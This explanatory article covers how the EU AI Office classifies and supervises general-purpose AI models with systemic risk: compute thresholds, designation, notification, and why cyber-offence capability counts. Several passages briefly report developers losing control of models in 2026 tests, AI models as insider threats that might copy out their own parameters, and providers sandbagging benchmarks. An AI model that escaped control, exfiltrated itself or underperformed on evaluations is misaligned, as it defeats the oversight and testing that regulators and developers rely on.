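# How the EU AI Office evaluates general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and why cybersecurity counts as one

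## What is the EU AI Office, and what does it supervise?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and much other software. It works under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act imposes duties on every company that brings such a model to the EU market, and additional duties on companies whose models are advanced enough to pose a "systemic risk". One such risk is that a model helps people break into computer systems. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing models itself, ordering changes and fining companies.

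### Models and systems

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems. The definition applies regardless of how the developer releases the model. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's current wording.

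OpenAI's GPT models fit this description. ChatGPT, which runs on them, is legally an AI system, meaning a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. The model is the trained network, and the system combines it with an interface, account controls, filters and any tools the network can use. If a travel company pays for access to the same GPT model and builds a booking assistant on it, the assistant is a second system that uses the same model, and the travel company is a "downstream provider".

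The distinction largely determines who supervises what. Models have their own rules partly because a dangerous ability in one model can turn up in every product that relies on it. Another reason, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, is that companies building on a model need its developer to tell them what the model can and cannot do before they can meet their own obligations.

Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission's guidelines use a proxy. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps, and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. That much computation is roughly what it takes to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on a large dataset. The threshold is low compared with the one for presumed systemic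 risk, which is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines allow exceptions for narrow models above the 10^23 threshold and versatile models below it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Who counts as the provider

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time, and the European Commission reads this broadly. Offering the model for download counts, and so does offering access through a cloud service or an API, the interface through which other software calls the model. Internal use can also count if the company needs the model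 to deliver a product or service to others, or if that use affects the rights of people in the EU.

Article 2 applies the Act to these providers if they supply the EU market, whether they are based in the Union or in a third country. This matters because most of the leading providers are based outside the EU. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names five signatories of the voluntary Code of Practice, of which four (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) are American and one, Mistral AI, is French. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it places a model on the market, which gives the AI Office a contact there. Some open-source developers are exempt from appointing one, but never for a model with systemic risk.

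If a company releases a model only outside the EU and someone else builds it into a product for Europeans, the original developer is still the provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the company that brought the model in becomes the provider instead. Companies that adapt another firm's model rarely become providers. Under the Commission's test, they do if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

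Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model has a matching exception. The obligations apply once the company releases the model, according to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. However, a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, and it may well learn this before release. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but that reading could be challenged under Article 2(8).

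### Where the AI Office sits

The AI Office is part of a European Commission department, not a separate regulator. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it in the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT) and made it subject to that department's annual management plan. Article 3(47) of the AI Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission would therefore decide whether to fine a model provider, and the AI Office would do the preparatory work.

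Under the 2024 decision, the AI Office investigates possible breaches by AI companies and also supports the faster roll-out of trustworthy AI and the competitiveness of the EU economy. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units. One handles regulation and compliance, and another handles AI safety. The other four cover robotics and research excellence, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health, so the office's staff of more than 125 does much besides enforcement.

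Article 88 of the AI Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, gives the European Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. The Commission's *Recital 162* gives the reason as making the best use of centralised expertise. Otherwise, each of the 27 member states would have had to find people able to test the most advanced models.

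National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, supervise most AI systems, including the travel company's booking assistant. If an authority needs something from the developer of the underlying model, it can ask the Commission to use its powers.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act. It widened the AI Office's competence over AI systems but did not change its competence over models.

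The AI Office already had a supervisory role where the same provider had developed both an AI system and its underlying model. That role now extends to cases where the two developers belong to the same corporate group. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. So it supervises both ChatGPT and the model behind it. National authorities still supervise AI systems in some sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, even where one company makes both the system and the model.

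Articles 75a to 75d gave the AI Office new tools for supervising the AI systems it is responsible for, including inspections of business premises, binding commitments and daily penalty payments. Its powers over model providers are separate and are set out in Articles 88 to 94, which the amendments did not change. In March 2026, when the Omnibus was still a proposal, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described it as a further centralisation of enforcement. This did not affect enforcement for models, where the AI Office already had "sole authority".

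The Omnibus also postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, but it did not postpone the requirements for providers of general-purpose models.

### The Board, the Scientific Panel and ENISA

Several other bodies advise the AI Office, and none of them can order a provider to do anything.

The AI Board consists of representatives of the Member States and coordinates the national authorities so that they apply the Act in the same way. One of the representatives chairs the Board, and the AI Office provides its secretariat, according to the governance rules in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII*.

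The Scientific Panel supplies technical judgement about models. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of its 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland is the chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium is the vice-chair. The Commission says the experts' fields include cyber-offence risks and measuring training compute. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars experts from working for a model provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths of the experts must be nationals of the EU or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Eleven of the 60 come from elsewhere, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

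The panel advises on which models pose systemic risk and how to test them, and it can send the AI Office a formal warning, known as a qualified alert. Its members may also conduct model evaluations under Article 92, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

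ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, is a separate agency with a permanent seat on the Advisory Forum, alongside industry, academia and civil society. It contributes cybersecurity knowledge, but its seat gives it no authority over models, even when the risk is a cyberattack.

### Two meanings of "evaluation"

Both providers and the AI Office "evaluate" models, and the two activities have different legal footings.

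Any company whose model poses systemic risk must test it with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, whether or not the regulator asks. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm, and the company must document the work. The company runs the tests itself or pays someone else to, so the results it publishes are its own account of its product.

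The AI Office may evaluate a model but does not have to. Under Article 92, the Commission may test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so on its behalf. Separately, the 2024 decision charged the AI Office with developing tools, methods and benchmarks for measuring what models can do. That work can go on for years without an official test of any particular company's model, so neither a provider's published test results nor a new benchmark from the AI Office shows that the Office has examined a model.

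### How the rules came into force

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2024 | The decision creating the AI Office takes effect |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission receives the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of model providers start to apply |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission appoints the Scientific Panel |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
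| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers start to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

For a year, providers had legal duties that the European Commission could not yet enforce. During that time, the Commission worked with providers, especially those that had signed the Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they meet their duties. If a signatory had not carried out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith.

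That leniency ended on 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare, the AI Office could only engage informally with providers before that date, but now it "can compel" them. Older models still have until August 2027 to comply, though this extension matters less as companies replace them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

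## When does a model count as posing systemic risk?

Under EU law, a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. So far, classification has depended mostly on training compute, because a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to meet the first condition.

### What the definitions require

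Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore depends on how capable other models are, not on how dangerous a model is. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission rejects a fixed level and expects the standard to change as capabilities increase. A model that was at the frontier in 2024 may be well behind it in 2026, even if the model itself has not changed.

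It comes in with Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk. The wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, has four elements:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A problem that weak and strong models share equally, such as an occasional wrong date, would not qualify.
- It must have "a significant impact on the Union market".
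- That impact must come either from the models' reach or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects can be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so the Commission does not have to wait for harm.
- The risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, from the model into the many products that other companies build on it.

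The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives two examples of systemic risk: models could make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, and people could lose control of models that act autonomously. Help with cyberattacks is another systemic risk.

This definition does not clearly cover models whose risk comes only from their reach. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that a model of ordinary ability can pose systemic risk because very many people use it. They cite Recital 111, which mentions high-impact capabilities "or" a significant impact on the market due to reach. Under Article 3(65), however, reach is only one way for a risk to affect the market, and the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission classified a model of ordinary ability solely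 because of its user numbers, the provider could cite Article 3(65) to challenge the decision in court.

### The two routes in Article 51

The first route, in Article 51(1)(a), covers models with high-impact capabilities, as evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A model that meets this condition enters the category immediately, without a Commission decision, and its provider takes on the extra duties. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus did not change either provision.

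The second route, in Article 51(1)(b), is a Commission decision known as designation. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. It has to have regard to the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Prighter's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* and the Austrian regulator RTR set out between them:

- (a) the number of parameters
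- (b) the quality or size of the dataset, for example in tokens (the word fragments that language models process)
- (c) training compute, or a combination of stand-ins for it, such as estimated cost, training time or energy use
- (d) the kinds of input and output the model handles, including unusual ones such as biological sequences
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use
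- (f) whether it has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access
- (g) the number of registered end-users

The Annex does not weight these criteria, and Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment. A model with 10,000 business users is presumed to meet criterion (f), but it does not automatically pose systemic risk, because the Commission must still consider the other criteria. The Annex sets no threshold for end-users.

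In practice, compute almost entirely determines whether a model qualifies by the first route, though formally it is only a shortcut. When the European Commission issued its guidelines, it had not yet adopted the delegated acts (secondary legislation that it writes itself) specifying which other tests show high-impact capabilities. Until it does, the guidelines include only two triggers for notification, both based on compute: the 10^25 threshold and a separate one for companies that modify an existing high-impact model.

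Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and finds that it matches the best models in the world. Under Article 51(1)(a), the model poses systemic risk and the provider already has the extra duties. But the guidelines don't require the provider to notify anyone, so the Commission would have to find out about the model by other means.

### How to count training compute

For many large language models, the guidelines accept a simple approximation:

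compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. The network first processes the token to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). It then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token.

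Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 37% below the threshold.

A provider can also calculate training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the European Commission's worked examples uses the H100, a common Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes that it runs at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks. The Commission estimated in early 2025 that a training run of this size cost tens of millions of euros.

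The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which under Recital 111 includes all activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that another AI model produces). A model whose main training run falls below the threshold can therefore still end up above it. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model uses its own 400-billion-parameter model to write 5 trillion tokens of exercises and solutions, keeps the best tenth, and trains the smaller model on that tenth. Generating text takes only the forward step, so it requires about two operations per parameter per token.

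| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Original training of the 70-billion-parameter model | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Generating 5 trillion tokens with the 400-billion-parameter model | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| Training on the best 500 billion tokens | 0.2 × 10^24 |
| Total | 10.5 × 10^24, or about 1.05 × 10^25 |

The compute used to generate the discarded tokens counts too, because the company needed those tokens to find the good ones. If it had downloaded the same 500 billion tokens from a public source, the total would be only 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other online data. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model does not count in either case. Nor does compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, or reward models, which grade a model's answers during training.

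Further training alone can have the same effect, but the 70-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold only if later stages made up about 37% of its total compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that later stages made up roughly 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length. They expect compute to keep shifting towards later stages.

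Providers' estimates may be off by up to 30%, as long as providers document their assumptions. They must also keep counting after release, because the Commission treats everything a provider later does to a model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Article 52 gives providers two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model meets the threshold or they learn that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the two weeks start then. The notification should give the compute figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider arrived at it.

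At that point there is no trained model to examine. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know one to three weeks before the final training run that they will cross the threshold, and note that the regulator may learn little about risk from such an early notice. They would prefer developers to notify in stages, submitting more detail once training is complete and again when the model is final.

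When notifying the Commission, the provider can argue that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced despite its compute. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. The provider of the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above, which used 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, would have a much better case than the provider of a model that used fifty times as much.

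Classification depends on what a model can do, regardless of its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model that could write attack code poses systemic risk even if its provider has trained it to refuse requests for such code. The refusals count later, as part of the provider's duty to reduce the risk.

If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. The duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

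The Commission can designate a model in two situations. The first is when a provider should have notified the Commission about the model but did not. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces the relevant sentence of Article 52(1), which applies once the Commission "becomes aware" of such a model. The provider's duties then date back to when the model met the condition, and the Commission may fine the provider. The second is when the model qualifies under the Annex XIII criteria. In that case, the duties start when the provider learns of the designation, and after six months it can ask for a reassessment if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider can ask again after another six months.

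### Which models are in the category?

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no list appears to be public. The notifications are not public either, so outsiders cannot tell how many models the Commission has on file, whether it has accepted any rebuttals, or whether it has designated any models.

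The AI Office can send a formal request for information to any provider of a general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk. The first such requests, which Mätzler describes, therefore do not show whether the recipients' models count as posing systemic risk.

Outsiders can only estimate compute from what companies disclose about their models. In early 2025, the European Commission wrote that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. A year later, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months.

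### When a company modifies someone else's model

Many European companies adapt existing general-purpose models. The European Commission treats them as providers of new models only if their modifications significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb for a significant change is a threshold of one third of the original training compute. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened".

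For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third of the original compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Very few companies would use that much compute to adapt a model, and the Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the test. If the original developer has not disclosed its compute and the modifier cannot estimate it, the threshold for models with systemic risk is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Oddly, a company that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to adapt the 400-billion-parameter model does not become the provider of the modified model if it knows the original figure, but does if it can neither obtain nor estimate that figure.

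A company that becomes the provider of a modified high-impact model takes on all the duties for systemic risk, including notification. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen what such a large modification would do.

The one-third threshold could miss important modifications. Erben and colleagues note that fine-tuning and similar techniques can substantially improve specific capabilities with comparatively little compute. Someone could train a freely downloadable model on examples of working attacks and stay far below the threshold. That might well change the systemic risk significantly, which is the Commission's underlying test. The guidelines call the threshold "indicative", so the Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider, but a company reading the guidelines would reasonably assume that it was not one.

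### The dispute over the compute threshold

A fixed compute threshold can include models that are no longer remarkable and exclude some that are.

The first error comes from growth in training compute. According to Erben and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest training runs grow at least 64-fold in three years. The drafters chose the 10^25 threshold in 2023 to identify the most advanced models of the time, and models well behind the frontier now exceed it.

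Better data, architectures and training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute every year, so a model below the compute threshold can do what once took a model far above it. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, observe that capability can depend heavily on the quality of the training data, which a count of operations does not capture. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, further weakens the link between compute and capability, because the small model gains some of the large one's ability without the compute used to train it.

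Another problem is that cumulative compute under the Act includes the compute used to train a model, but not the compute the model uses to answer users. OpenAI's o1 and its successors work through a problem at length before answering, and they do better with more time. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP that can try a thousand ways into a server may succeed where a larger model fails on its first attempt.

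Small specialised models may be the most serious objection to using a compute threshold for cybersecurity. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates only weakly with overall performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. Hacking is a fairly narrow set of tasks, so a small model that is very good at it might be far below the threshold. If the model is good at nothing else, it may not count as general-purpose, and then the Commission cannot designate it, because Article 51 covers only general-purpose models.

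CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, also objects to the one-dimensional compute thresholds on principle. The AI Act started out as a technologically neutral law that regulated AI systems according to their use, and CERRE regards the thresholds as a significant departure from that approach.

Defenders of the threshold mostly accept that compute is a rough measure. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that it is still the most suitable one for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Compute correlates with capabilities and risks, a company can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. By contrast, developers can run benchmarks only once a model exists, and user numbers are available only after release.

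For the main training run, compute also tracks capability more closely than the objections might suggest. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which larger training runs consistently gave better predictions of text. When methods become more efficient, companies have tended to put the savings into bigger models instead of spending less. The threshold also spares small firms, since only well-funded developers can afford to cross it.

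Exceeding the 10^25 FLOP threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, the Commission can change the number by delegated act, and it can also designate models below the threshold. These safeguards work better when the threshold covers an unremarkable model, because the provider has every reason to object and holds the evidence. The provider of a dangerous model below the threshold has little reason to come forward, and designation works only if the Commission or the Scientific Panel notices the model and has the staff to build a case. A small model with strong hacking skills could therefore be missed.

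### Raise the threshold, or replace it?

The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, recruited 15 outside experts to work on these questions and published six studies in October 2025. The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, arguing that 10^25 captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted it to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a regulator to examine properly, with a review twice a year. Alternatively, the threshold could adjust automatically as the most advanced models use more compute, for example by staying at one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. At 10^26, the 400-billion-parameter model would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk.

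Whether that is an improvement depends on what the threshold is for. It has to rise as training runs grow if the aim is to watch the newest models, but fall as methods become more efficient if the aim is to catch every model above a certain level of ability. Article 3(64) points towards the first aim, because it defines high-impact capabilities relative to the best models. But a model that can break into a hospital's network does not lose that ability when a better model comes out. It may become less dangerous if defenders use the better model to fix their software first, though that depends on how quickly hospitals install the fixes. Erben and colleagues count this kind of adaptation as a reason to raise the threshold.

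Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed measuring capability directly. Their method takes models' scores on a set of benchmarks and uses principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. In earlier work they cite, three such combinations explained 97% of the variation. The weights give each model an overall score, and a model counts as having high-impact capabilities if it reaches the score of a reference model. They demonstrated the method with four benchmarks and more than 30 models, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, but left the actual choice of reference to the regulator. Models that do poorly on individual benchmarks would not have to take the rest.

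This would catch an efficient model that the compute threshold misses, but it has drawbacks. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models have long overtaken it, which shows why the proposal includes an update every six months. Providers would also have a reason to make their models underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging. The suggested benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and machine learning but not hacking, so a model that specialises in hacking could still be missed.

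Röttger and colleagues worked on reach, which they define as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Under their proposal, providers above a certain size would report monthly user numbers. They worry that a political or cultural slant that hardly matters in one conversation can gradually shift public opinion across millions of them. They consider this harm less severe than what a highly capable model might do, but almost certainly already happening. Reach is a poor guide to cyberattacks, though, since a single group of attackers with access may be enough.

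None of this has changed the law so far. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. In July, the Digital Omnibus left the threshold at 10^25, though it was the obvious occasion to change it. The Commission can change it without another law, because Article 51(3) directs it to amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Such an act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

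## Why does the EU treat cyber-offence capability as a systemic risk?

The EU treats cyber-offence capability as a systemic risk because a single model skilled at hacking could help many attackers target many organisations at once. This argument is strong for the newest models' capabilities but weaker for most of the AI-assisted attacks that investigators saw in 2026, which relied on familiar weaknesses and partly on cheap models that anyone can download.

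### Cyber offence in the AI Act and the Code

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk without mentioning cyberattacks, but Recital 110 lists "offensive cyber capabilities" among the risks that international work on AI had already identified. According to the recital, a model could help an attacker find vulnerabilities (flaws in software that let someone do what the owner never intended), exploit them, or run the operation. The recital also covers interference with critical infrastructure and events that set off a chain reaction across "an entire city". The risk depends on a model's abilities, the tools it can use, how its provider releases it and how easily someone can remove its guardrails.

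Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves. The Code of Practice gives a more practical definition in Appendix 1 of its safety and security chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). It describes cyber offence as the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems. A model can contribute by making attacks significantly easier to start, for example if it lets someone who cannot program break into a bank, or significantly more damaging, for example if it lets an experienced gang attack a thousand companies instead of ten. A model that only improves the grammar of scam emails would probably do neither.

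CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary of the Code that signatories must always assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. These risks can overlap. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. The incidents involved hacking skills, but they also raised the question of whether the developers had control of their models.

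A provider that refused to sign the Code would still have to assess systemic risks under Article 55, and it would find it hard to exclude hacking from them because a recital of the Act mentions it.

### Two meanings of "cybersecurity"

In the rules for these models, "cybersecurity" can mean what a model can do to other people's systems or how well the provider protects the model itself. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 114 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risks* covers both by calling on providers to identify and mitigate systemic risks and to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The next recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*, extends that protection to the model's physical infrastructure, such as the data centres that house it.

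The two are connected because a stolen model has no effective safeguards. A thief wants the model's parameters, which don't include the filters, account checks and monitoring that run on the provider's servers. The stolen model is still trained to refuse certain requests, but the thief can undo that with further training. The provider also can't cut off the thief's access to the model, as it could for a customer who misused its service.

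A model that is good at breaking into networks could also help someone steal other models. The outside attacker described in the Code is a team of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. If AI makes hacking cheaper, that team can do more with the same budget, and the provider needs better defences to keep it out. The Code also counts AI models among possible "insider threats", in case a model copies its own parameters out of the company.

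These protections apply only to unreleased parameters. If a developer publishes a model for download, anyone can legally and effortlessly do what the thief did. Release strategy therefore matters a great deal for cyber offence, and the Code lists it as a possible source of systemic risk, along with theft and the removal of guardrails.

### Does cyber offence fit the legal definition?

The first requirement is that the risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. People were breaking into computers long before language models existed, and guessing weak passwords does not take an advanced model, but finding a way through a well-protected network is harder. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), two OpenAI models broke into such a network in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve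 Zero Energy*, 2026). This is strong evidence that some hacking abilities appear only in the most advanced models.

A given level of hacking skill may be specific to the most advanced models for less than a year. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) cites AISI reporting that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best models by four to six months. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore expects similar hacking skills in open models during 2027. This is awkward for a definition of systemic risk tied to the most advanced models, because a skill could do the most harm later, once it is cheap and widespread. The fixed compute threshold helps a little, since it still covers large older models.

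The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. An attack that stopped card payments or cut off electricity in several member states would qualify. No AI-assisted attack on that scale appears to have hit the EU, but foreseeable harm also counts. The Commission can therefore rely on test results and on what attackers have done without AI.

Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. Hacking skill spreads this way when other companies build on a model without blocking that skill. Hacking tools are also part of this chain. Several tools that attackers used in 2026 are software frameworks that connect to a model and direct it through the stages of an attack. When a better model comes out, users can switch to it and improve the whole tool without rewriting it.

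The Code also lists characteristics that make a risk more serious but are not required by the definition. Cyber offence has most of them, though the risk depends little on a model's reach. Attacks can unfold faster than anyone can respond, one failure can cause others, and a few people can do disproportionate harm.

### Why attacks can reach so many organisations

Most organisations depend on software they did not write. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an analysis by the software security company Black Duck, in which 98% of codebases contained open-source components (code that anyone may reuse). In the critical industries the plan lists, between 80% and 89% of codebases had a high-risk or critical vulnerability. An attacker who finds a flaw in a popular component can try to exploit it against everyone who uses it.

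Shared software also makes failures happen together. Suppose that each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance of a serious break-in every year. If the hospitals' risks are independent, about ten of them suffer a break-in each year, and national response teams can probably cope. Now suppose instead that the whole risk comes from one component that all of them use. In 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the remaining year attackers can get into all 1,000. The average is still ten a year, but no country has enough specialists to restore 1,000 hospitals at once. (The numbers are invented, and real risks lie somewhere between the two cases.)

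Models add to this because they can work in parallel. Skilled hackers are scarce and have to choose their targets, whereas someone with enough computing power can run a thousand copies of a model. If an attack succeeds against one organisation in a hundred, a human team that attacks twenty organisations a year will break into one every five years on average. A thousand copies with the same success rate, each attacking a different organisation, would break into about ten in the time a single attack takes.

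AI also makes attacks cheaper. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology and security, said that the price of a major vulnerability on the grey market can exceed €1 million, while AI creates exploits in minutes or hours for a fraction of what human experts cost. She was presenting a policy at the time, but test results also suggest that attacks are becoming cheaper. KBY Technologies gives a median cost of $168 for each successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's test network. At that price, attacking 1,000 similar networks would cost $168,000. Real networks have people monitoring them, so attacks would probably cost more, but the price could rise a great deal before it deterred a criminal gang that expects a large ransom.

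Defenders, meanwhile, need time to fix flaws. When someone reports one, the software's maintainers have to confirm it, write a fix and publish it. Every organisation that uses the software then has to hear about the fix, test it and install it, which may mean restarting a machine that a hospital ward needs. Publishing the fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can prepare an exploit while slower organisations are still unprotected. The European Commission considers fixes harder to install than to release, and expects this bottleneck to get worse as AI finds more flaws.

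### What the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 leave out

The EU has other cybersecurity laws. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software on the EU market to design their products securely and deal with vulnerabilities throughout the products' life cycle. The NIS2 Directive requires organisations in 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport, health and public administration, to manage their cybersecurity risks. The Digital Operational Resilience Act covers the financial sector.

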